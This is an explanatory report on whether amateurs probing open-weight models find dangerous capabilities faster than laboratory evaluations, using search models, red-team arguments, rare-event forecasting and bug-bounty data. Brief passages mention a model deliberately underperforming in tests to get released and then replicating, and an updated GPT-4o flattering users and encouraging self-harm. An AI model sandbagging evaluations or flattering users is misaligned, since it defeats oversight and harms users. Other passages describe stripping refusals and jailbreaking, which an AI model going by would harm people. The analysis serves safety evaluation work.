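# Do many amateurs working on open-weight AI models find dangerous capabilities sooner than laboratory evaluations do?

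## The question, and what "faster" means

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Some developers keep this file private and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API). ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models like this. Other developers publish the file, and a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. Most of the capable ones are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

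Publishing a model opens it to a crowd, meaning many people who work separately, mostly without specialist training, and with no one assigning the work. They may come across dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if used, such as serious help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. Another is autonomous replication, in which a model or agent (a model that acts through software tools) sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help at each step. Developers and government institutes employ small expert teams to look for the same capabilities. Whether the crowd finds them sooner depends a good deal on what counts as finding a capability and on the date from which the time is measured.

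### Latent capability and elicitation

Nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights, so people have to test the model, and the result depends on how they test it. A latent capability is something a model can do under the right prompt, tools or training but does not show by default. Elicitation means using those methods to draw out the most a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation got out of a model and what someone later gets out of it.

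For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws. That was higher than two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had kept the same underlying network. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a mass of text. So the network underneath GLM-5.2 could already have reached GLM-5.3's scores in June, given the right training.

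Training on this scale may create a skill instead of drawing out an existing one, and the line between the two is blurry. The distinction matters less for an open-weight model because users can train it too, though few of them could pay for as much training as Z.ai did.

### What the experts do, and what the public does

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a planned attempt to measure a model's dangerous abilities, ideally in the weeks before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes one for the company's open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Staff first tested what the models knew about weapons-related science and offensive hacking, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Four outside organisations then got early access, including FAR.AI, which tried to elicit dangerous biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research, which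 looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples or tasks) to comply with harmful requests, and repeated the dangerous-capability tests on them. Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. A dangerous model would meet that standard if an equally dangerous one were already available.

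In an evaluation like this, someone decides who looks for what. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the decisions: the scope of testing, the members of the red team (a group asked to attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses), the model versions they get and the format of their reports. OpenAI concedes there that no single process can capture every risk.

The effort put into a laboratory evaluation is also limited. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran each model about ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One run of the attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hobbyist can afford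 that, though AISI's experts also had to build the simulated network. AISI did no special elicitation, and it thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do.

Some open-weight models reach the public without any published evaluation by their developer. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, only once its weights were public. In such cases, government experts start testing on the same day as everyone else, and only the developer has a head start.

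People who have a model's weights fine-tune them, merge several models into one, and build harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Many remove the model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can also trivially switch off any separate filter that a developer ships with a model. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

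The number of people who probe open-weight models for dangerous capabilities is unknown, and download counts can easily overstate it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but most people who download a model presumably want it for ordinary work.

### Who claims what

The best-known recent statement in favour of wide public testing is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July. By early August it had 235 corporate signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine models and identify their vulnerabilities, and that "AI safety may depend on giving more people the ability to test" them. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief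 executive, shared the letter, commenting that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

This report tests a sharper claim than the signatories make, since they write more about vulnerabilities than capabilities and do not mention speed. A dangerous capability may appear only under some unusual combination of prompt, tools and further training. A small team can try only a small fraction of these combinations in a few weeks. Thousands of people with different aims will try more of them, so they should find the capability sooner.

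Some professional testers would accept the point about small teams. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi of Cisco describes "a crisis in benchmarking". Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for others, says in the same article that his team would have to buy secret software flaws on the exploit market for a harder hacking test.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more guarded version of the case in the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. He expects open weights to help safety research outside the companies and to make society more aware of what AI can do, and he thinks these benefits may outweigh even large harms from misuse. But he would probably oppose release once models can replicate autonomously. Someone would have to detect that ability before a model's weights are released,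 and a crowd that works on published weights would get them too late to do so. A commenter on the essay also doubted the benefit to safety research, having seen little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, took the other side three days after the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, he rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wrote that such questions "should be empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing, not assumed in advance".

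Amodei's proposal depends on laboratories finding capabilities before crowds do, though he does not say so outright. A test before release is enough only if it finds roughly what the public would find afterwards. The strongest form of the claim that laboratories are faster is that a few specialists, working on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, can stand in for the public before the developer decides whether to release it.

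Both camps in the dispute have money at stake, according to *MIT Technology Review* coverage that *Media Monitor* (2026) cites. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips that people use to run open models.

### Three clocks

"Sooner" needs a starting point and an endpoint. This report uses three clocks. The training clock runs from the end of a model's training to the discovery of a capability. The release clock runs from the day the public can download the model to the same discovery. The response clock also starts at the end of training, but it stops later, when somebody who can act on the discovery knows about it, such as the developer, the maker of a vulnerable program or a health agency.

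Suppose a laboratory finds a capability 20 days after training ends. The developer publishes the weights on day 60, and a hobbyist finds the same capability three days after that. The hobbyist needed three days of access where the laboratory needed 20, which is an impressive result on the release clock. On the training clock the hobbyist arrived on day 63, 43 days behind. More generally, let R be the number of days between training and release, L the days the laboratory needs and c the days the crowd needs once it has the weights. The laboratory comes first whenever

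L < R + c.

However quickly amateurs work, they can find a capability first on the training clock only if the laboratory did not find it during R.

A count of discoveries made after release is therefore biased in favor of amateurs. Every new discovery in it is one that the laboratory missed or did not disclose, and the count omits any successes that the laboratory has not published.

GLM-5.3 shows how the answer can depend on which clock is used. When Z.ai published the model's hacking scores on 14 August, only selected security partners had access. On the training clock, Z.ai therefore established that the model was good at hacking before the public could test it. By late September anyone could download the weights. On 29 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, added the more specific finding that GLM-5.3 could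 turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

That result came from researchers, not hobbyists, but they worked outside the company that made the model. Their finding is more useful to a browser maker than a benchmark score because it points to the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Outsiders were late on the training clock but may well have been first on the response clock for this danger.

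### Capability, permission and propensity

Much of what people report as a dangerous capability is actually permission or propensity. Capability is what a model can do when its user has arranged everything to help it succeed. Permission is whether the model will comply with a request. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, changes permission but not capability. Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. For example, a model told to copy itself might refuse, comply but fail at the third step, or succeed but never attempt it unasked. Only the last result demonstrates a capability for autonomous replication.

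Refusals are easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers asked again a few times until it complied, then measured how many tasks it solved. Thinking Machines found that removing the refusals from Inkling did not reveal substantially greater capability on its tests. The 7,000 models without safeguards are therefore strong evidence that amateurs are good at removing refusals, but weak evidence that they find new capabilities. A model that has stopped refusing may produce a confident-sounding laboratory protocol that does not work, and the person who prompted it may not be able to tell.

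In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and people outside the company found after release that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Ordinary use is well suited to exposing a propensity like this because the model shows it without special effort by the user. A capability that needs a custom harness and a week of fine-tuning is much less likely to be found by accident.

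A model's propensities can also hide its capabilities. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay worried that a model could deliberately do badly in internal tests, be published because of the results, and then replicate.

Surfacing a capability means finding it and showing it in a way that others can check. A capability that one person has drawn out at home is still unknown to everyone else, so the response clock cannot stop until someone surfaces it. Surfacing is a separate skill from jailbreaking and elicitation.

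### How far open models trail closed ones

When amateurs find a capability in an open-weight model, closed models may already have had it for some time, depending on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated this lag in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index.

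This test is lenient because an open model counted as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the analysts' statistical resamplings of the benchmark data. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. An earlier study by Epoch AI, from October 2025, put the average lag at three months.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

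AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, although Z.ai's own CyberGym figures showed it ahead of closed rivals.

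The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, treats a lag of about six months as a warning period, in which closed models show what open ones will soon be able to do. If that is right, a person who finds a hacking skill in an open-weight model on the day of its release has usually found something a closed laboratory could have measured months earlier. The release matters a great deal to defenders because anyone can now use the skill without filters or monitoring, but the capability itself is usually not new.

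The lag is an average, though, and it mostly compares models as their developers released them. Amateurs are most likely to find something new among abilities that appear only after modifications that closed developers do not let their customers make.

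## A model of many weak searchers against a few strong ones

Suppose that a person who works for one day has a chance p of finding a particular capability, and that each day is a fresh, independent try. A single day fails with probability 1 − p, and n days all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The variable n is the number of person-days, so ten people working for three days gives the same n as three people working for ten. When p is small, the answer depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of finds.

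If 20 laboratory experts search for 30 days, each with a 1 in 200 chance per day of finding a dangerous capability, they put in 600 person-days, can expect three finds, and have a 95% chance of at least one. If 10,000 amateurs search for the same 30 days, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per day, they put in 300,000 person-days and can expect the same results. Each amateur is 500 times less likely than an expert to find something on a given day, but there are 500 times as many amateurs. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a large enough crowd can match a few experts even when each member has very little skill.

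Even with a tie of this kind, the amateurs usually find the capability later than the experts on the training clock. If the experts have their 30 days before release, the amateurs can find it first only in the 5% of cases where the experts found nothing. With 60 days, that share falls to about 0.25%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Many capabilities take several steps in a row to find, such as building a harness, fine-tuning the model to use it and then setting up a realistic task. Suppose experts are ten times better than amateurs at each step, and each expert still has a 1 in 200 chance per day of completing the whole chain. An amateur's daily chance is then 1 in 200,000 for a three-step chain and 1 in 2 million for a four-step chain. The laboratory's chance of finding the capability stays at 95%, while the crowd's drops to about 78% with three steps and about 14% with four. To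 reach 95% on the four-step chain, the crowd would have to grow from 10,000 people to 200,000.

That calculation assumes that each amateur works through the whole chain alone. Others can start further along if people publish each step as they solve it. If the three steps are equally hard, an expert's 1 in 200 chance means about 17% per step, and an amateur's chance is about 1.7%. Among 10,000 amateurs, roughly 170 would then solve a given step on any given day, so a crowd that shared its progress would finish the chain within days. This speed depends heavily on whether amateurs can tell that a step has worked and whether they publish it in a form that others can use.

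Experts may also have blind spots. If they never try a certain kind of approach, their p is zero for any capability that needs it, however many person-days they spend. Suppose this is true of one dangerous capability in five. The laboratory's average chance then falls from 95% to 76%, and hiring more people with the same habits can't raise it above 80%, because only the crowd can find the other fifth. Such blind spots are probably the best reason to expect amateurs to find things that professionals miss.

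But amateurs are not independent of one another either. They download the same modified models, follow the same guides and paste the same prompts. If every ten amateurs count as only one independent searcher, the effective n falls from 300,000 to 30,000 and the crowd's chance falls to 26%. Sharing a solved step saves work, but sharing a hunch about where to look can lower the crowd's chance by sending everyone to the same place. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that groups do better when their members keep different approaches for a while.

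The formula describes one capability at a time, but capabilities differ enormously in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how such differences affect the average success rate. They used data from language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and from repeated attempts to jailbreak models with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average of these chances usually fell much more slowly, because a few problems or prompts had a tiny chance of success per attempt and took very many attempts.

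Enlarging a crowd would also help little if some capabilities were much harder for its members to find. Suppose each amateur has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of finding any given capability in one half of all dangerous capabilities, and a 1 in 10 million chance for any in the other half. The 10,000 amateurs would then find 49% of all dangerous capabilities in a month, and twice as many amateurs would find only 53%.

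Finally, somebody has to check what the searchers report. If a report takes h hours to check and a share v of the reports is real, each true find costs

h/v hours.

The share v is the confirmation rate, and the work of sorting true reports from false ones is triage. At two hours per report, a true find costs four hours if half the reports are real and 40 hours if one in 20 is. If each of the 10,000 amateurs sends in a single report during the month, triage takes 20,000 hours, or a month's work for about 125 people. With a smaller staff, a real discovery may wait in the queue for a long time, and the response clock keeps running. (Real values of v vary widely, as the history of the open-source program curl will show.)

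The hours needed to check a report depend on the kind of claim. Anyone can check a jailbreak by pasting it into the model. Checking whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen work might require a laboratory and several weeks. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups working on strategic and combinatorial problems, concluded that large groups may not be preferable when a problem is complex and a right answer is hard to demonstrate.

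### Does variety beat skill?

According to an old argument from software testing, a new tester is worth more than another day of testing by the same one. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, model a program with many bugs, each of which survives t random tests with probability e^(−Et), where E is the share of tests that trigger it. Testers soon catch the common bugs and leave the rare ones. In a large program, the chance that the next test fails therefore falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Measurements of IBM's mainframe operating systems had shown the same pattern.

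Real testers also concentrate on the parts of a program they know. Brady and colleagues say the testers' results show almost nothing about the rest. They report from experience that a debugging team quickly reaches diminishing returns, and that the next tester often finds several important bugs soon after. They recommend that testers work in parallel instead of one after another. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found support for the theory in 35 bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws). Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one program.

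If this holds for language models too, the worked example overstates both groups' chances. Suppose everyone runs out of new ideas after ten days. The experts' and the amateurs' chances of success both drop from 95% to 63%. The laboratory has to hire new people to raise its chance again, while a popular open-weight model keeps attracting unpaid newcomers. Programmers can fix a software bug once testers find it, but nobody can remove a capability from weights that people have already downloaded.

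The best-known claim that a varied group can outperform a more skilled one comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated searchers on a ring of 2,000 points, where each point had a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has three step sizes, say 1, 4 and 11, and keeps moving clockwise as long as one of those steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the previous one got stuck. Ten searchers picked at random reached an average value of 94.5, while the ten who did best alone reached 92.6. The best searchers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

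In a typical run, however, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so they were nearly equal to begin with. The simulation gives no reason to think that variety makes up for a gap as large as that between an expert and an amateur who is 500 times less likely to succeed.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that it is false as stated and argued that it is trivial once corrected. If there are six kinds of searcher, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty out of 10,000 random draws will all be copies of the single best kind, and by assumption they do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that everyone together beats one person alone. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen for maximum variety did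 worse than the median random group, so she thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than variety.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend the simulation but reject what many people have concluded from it. In their version, the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings, and they point to varied groups that regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson. But they note that a searcher who does well on one random ring has no advantage on the next, and is better described as lucky than as expert. When they made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, skill carried over from one ring to another and groups of the best usually won. An earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, adds that random groups again outperform groups of the best when there are many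 more step sizes to choose from, and that mixed groups of experts and non-experts do particularly well when members search at the same time.

Evidence from people is limited and mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes earlier work in which diversity beat ability when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on a statistical problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* ran its own replication and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when.

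Some searches on language models are much smoother than others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Thousands of people trying odd phrasings should do well in a search that jagged. Drawing out a skill is probably smoother, since a good harness or training method tends to help with many tasks, and people who have built many of them should be better at building the next. If so, the diversity argument supports crowds more strongly for getting a model to give harmful answers than for drawing out its skills.

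### Can a red team stand in for the public?

A laboratory may not need to find everything that the public could find. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a developer can test a model with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as the people the developer is worried about. If the red team can't get dangerous performance out of the model, those people presumably can't either.

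The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all lone terrorists combined, and each contractor is probably more skilled than a lone terrorist. They are not more competent than the whole open-source community, and the essay says that a developer probably cannot assemble a stand-in for all machine-learning researchers. But when that community publishes a better way to fine-tune a model or build a harness, the contractors can read about it too, so they keep up with the lone terrorists, who rely on the same publications.

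Comparing headcounts leaves out time. A hundred contractors working for 30 days put in 3,000 person-days. Ten attackers can match that in 300 days, and published weights stay available indefinitely. The contractors' greater skill may offset this if it is the relevant skill, but a contractor who is very good at prompting may know far less virology than one disaffected virologist. The comparison also covers only lone attackers, whereas a criminal group or a state agency could have more and better people than the red team.

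The red team can use only what the community has published by the time of the test. Attackers can also use whatever appears afterwards, including further training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3. Redwood Research recognises this problem and suggests that developers forecast such improvements and repeat their tests as methods advance. It says this works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. After an open release, the developer can do little about a bad result except warn people.

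The argument is therefore fairly good for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it needs a large safety margin to cover methods that don't exist yet. Even where it succeeds, it only puts an upper limit on the harm that certain attackers can do, and doesn't establish who finds capabilities first. Lone attackers can also use anything the open-source community finds and publishes, so they no longer have to be good at searching.

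### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Small teams can also make up for their size by estimating how often a behaviour will occur without waiting to see it. A tester needs about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of observing a 1-in-100,000 event at least once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make their estimates from a few hundred or a thousand queries.

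Their method uses the fact that a query which fails still carries information. If a tester puts the same query to a model many times, some small share of the answers may show the behaviour. They call that share the query's elicitation probability. The risk that at least one of n different queries succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the search formula with a separate chance for every query. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high chances, so the task is to predict how high those chances will go in a larger sample.

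To do this, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should fall roughly on a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed, then convert that score back into a probability. For example, they can use the top 1% and top 0.1% of 1,000 queries to predict the top 0.001%, which is about what the most effective of 100,000 queries would achieve.

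The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most effective query, 72% of forecasts across all sample sizes were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind of error because they lead the developer to think a model is safer than it is.

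One of their experiments compared weak and strong searchers. An automated red team could spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or on 10 to 100 times fewer written by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model was consistently the better choice. Always picking the one that won more often would have been right in 54% of the 223 settings. The forecasts picked correctly in 63% of settings, and in 79% of those where the difference was large. In one example, using Haiku to write ten times as many queries was the better choice.

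The method has serious limits for this question. It assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that attackers don't adapt to what they learn. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Most measured the probability of one specific harmful wording, a stand-in that Angell and colleagues criticise as hand-crafted. However, a smaller test that counted any answer with a telltale keyword also gave accurate forecasts. Jones and colleagues also forecast how readily a model would choose to move its own weights elsewhere, but they used multiple-choice questions, which measure propensity rather than ability.

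Newer methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Answers this rare are likely to appear if people try often enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead improves efficiency by repeatedly shifting samples towards half-finished answers that look likely to turn harmful.

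These techniques let a small team act as if its n were much larger, but they don't reduce its blind spots. A forecast from ordinary prompts can't cover what happens when someone fine-tunes the model on a new dataset or connects it to an unfamiliar tool, because no query in the sample resembles that use.

### Where a crowd should have the edge

On these assumptions, a crowd should do best with a capability that one person can reach in a single step, or in steps that people can recognise and pass on. It helps if professionals wouldn't usually try the approach and if anyone can check the result in minutes. The crowd also needs members who try different things and newcomers to replace those who run out of ideas. If time is counted from the model's training, the crowd can find the capability first only if the laboratory had little time before release or didn't look for it.

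Getting past refusals meets most of these conditions. Serious help with a biological weapon meets very few, since the work has many steps and checking the results is slow, expensive and dangerous. Autonomous replication is harder to classify. It requires a long chain of steps, and experts are probably much better at these, so amateurs working alone should do badly. But it is easy to tell when a copy is running on a second machine, and amateurs can share the code that got it there. Their chances probably depend more on how much of each other's work they can reuse than on how many of them try.

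## Bug bounties for browsers and websites

The search model used invented figures, but bug bounties have left records of real searches by outsiders. A company that runs a bounty publishes rules about which products people may attack and what it pays for each kind of flaw. Outsiders send in reports, and the company's security engineers triage them, pass the real flaws to the teams that can fix them and decide on the rewards. Hata, Guo and Babar explain in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* that companies generally pay only for the first report of a flaw that they can reproduce and fix.

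The most useful records come from web browsers, because staff and outsiders search the same software and file dated reports in the same database, which lets researchers compare what each group found. Nothing similar seems to exist for language models, where laboratories choose which results to publish and amateurs post theirs wherever they like. Firefox and Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome, are also open source, so outsiders can study the browsers' code, much as they can study an open-weight model. Someone testing a company's website usually sees only what any visitor sees, which is more like testing a closed model through its API.

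### What the bounties cost

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. The rewarded flaws made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

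SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* gives more figures from the study. The Chrome bounty cost $485 a day and the Firefox one $658, while one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases, the versions ordinary people use. Its most productive internal researcher found 263 flaws.

For about the price of one employee, Google learned of more flaws than its best employee found. That is a good bargain for Google, but it doesn't show that outsiders search better or faster. The daily cost covers only rewards, not the wages of the engineers who triage the reports. Those wages matter because most reports to Google lead to no product bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which used the company's internal data.

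The comparison also leaves out the unpaid time of hunters who found nothing, whereas an employee's salary covers the days when the search fails. Nobody recorded how many hunters tried or for how long, but suppose 1,000 people each spent ten days looking for flaws in Chrome over the three years. They would have needed about 27 days of work for each of the 371 finds. An employee who worked 700 days in that time and found 263 flaws would have needed fewer than three days for each. Bounty records give roughly the number of finds, which is np in the search formula, but not n or p separately.

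Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, estimate that a bounty on HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for other organisations, costs an average of $83,950 a year, for about 156 valid reports. Hiring one more software engineer would cost $65,133 in the first year. Like the earlier figures, the bounty estimate covers payments to hunters but not the time anyone spent searching or checking.

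### More hunters and newer targets

The study by Maillart and colleagues used the public reward records of 35 HackerOne bounties and supported the idea that each tester brings different skills. Three of its results are relevant to crowds of testers.

The number of bugs found in a bounty grew with the number of hunters, h, as

h^1.10.

Bounties with twice as many hunters therefore had about 2.14 times as many finds. In the search formula, extra people add less and less once somebody has probably found the capability. Most of these websites evidently had many more flaws than the hunters had found. But the exponent compares different bounties with one another, and a large, famous website may have both more flaws and more people looking for them, so the exponent doesn't show what would happen if one company doubled its own crowd. The records also list rewards, so they probably miss people who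 searched and earned nothing.

Few hunters found many bugs in any one bounty. The share who found more than x bugs fell roughly as 1/x^1.63, which would leave about 2% who found more than ten. (The paper gives the upper limit per hunter as about 40 bugs in one place and 400 in another.) Later bugs paid better, but not enough to offset the lower chance of reaching them. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the chance of reaching a hunter's k-th bug by the total reward to that point, and found that the product fell as k^−0.45 within a single bounty, to about a third of its starting value by the tenth bug. Across all bounties together, the product rose slowly, as k^0.19, so it made sense for hunters to move on to other targets.

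Finally, the number of discoveries per week fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of weeks since a bounty's launch. On that curve, the tenth week yields about 40% as many finds as the first, and the hundredth about 16%. Among the exceptions, Twitter's bounty produced bugs at a nearly constant rate, and the one for VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. Walshe and Simpson found that four of the six bounties they looked at had an early surge of discoveries, then a fairly steady rate.

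The early surge is the best evidence here that crowds find flaws quickly. When the delivery company Postmates opened its bounty, hunters found 75 vulnerabilities within a week. The company's own staff had been able to look for those flaws since they wrote the code, but they had either missed them or not looked very hard. A laboratory that does little testing before it publishes a model should expect something similar.

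New bounties also drew hunters away from old ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new bounty was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing bounty in the month it launched. People who experiment with language models mostly do so without rewards, but they too are likely to move on to the newest model. If so, public testing of an open-weight model would be intense for a few weeks and then decline as newer models appear.

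### Do outsiders find different flaws?

Outsiders can do more than save time only if they find vulnerabilities that staff would have missed. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) compared reports from outsiders and staff in the Chromium and Firefox databases up to September 2022.

| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports from staff | 13,137 | 4,229 |
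| Valid reports from outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| Outsiders' share | 48% | 30% |
| Stable-release flaws that someone else also reported | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Development-release flaws that someone else also reported | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Staff and outsiders reported different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses a piece of memory after giving it up. In Firefox, both groups reported the first kind most often, but outsiders found flaws most often in the code that represents web pages, and staff in a compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Outsiders also reported a larger share of the critical flaws than of the less severe ones.

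Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement the expertise of internal teams. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in an earlier study of Chromium alone, *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*. The conclusion is plausible, but part of the difference between what outsiders and staff find may come from timing. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of staff reports. Staff can remove many flaws during development, before most outsiders look, so outsiders largely report what is left. The same bias affects any count of capabilities found after a model's release.

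A difference in the lists also doesn't show that staff would never have found the outsiders' flaws. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, call whether staff would have found them a major open question. Answering it would require data on what a company's own code reviews, automated tests and security engineers would have caught without the bounty.

The last two rows of the table show the share of flaws that a second person independently reported, which ranged from 4% to 12% depending on the browser and the type of release. In Chromium, the chance of a second report was about 1% on the first day after the original report and about 0.2% on the tenth. Atefi and colleagues infer that several people find flaws from a limited pool of easy ones at nearly the same time, and that other flaws may stay hidden for long periods.

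These rates are low partly because developers fix the flaws. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to patch a flaw in a stable release and 12 days to patch one in a development release, and a patched flaw can't be rediscovered. Published weights don't change, so the chance that a second person finds the same capability can only grow with time. If one hobbyist finds a dangerous capability and keeps quiet, the low rates for browsers are little reason to think that others won't eventually find it.

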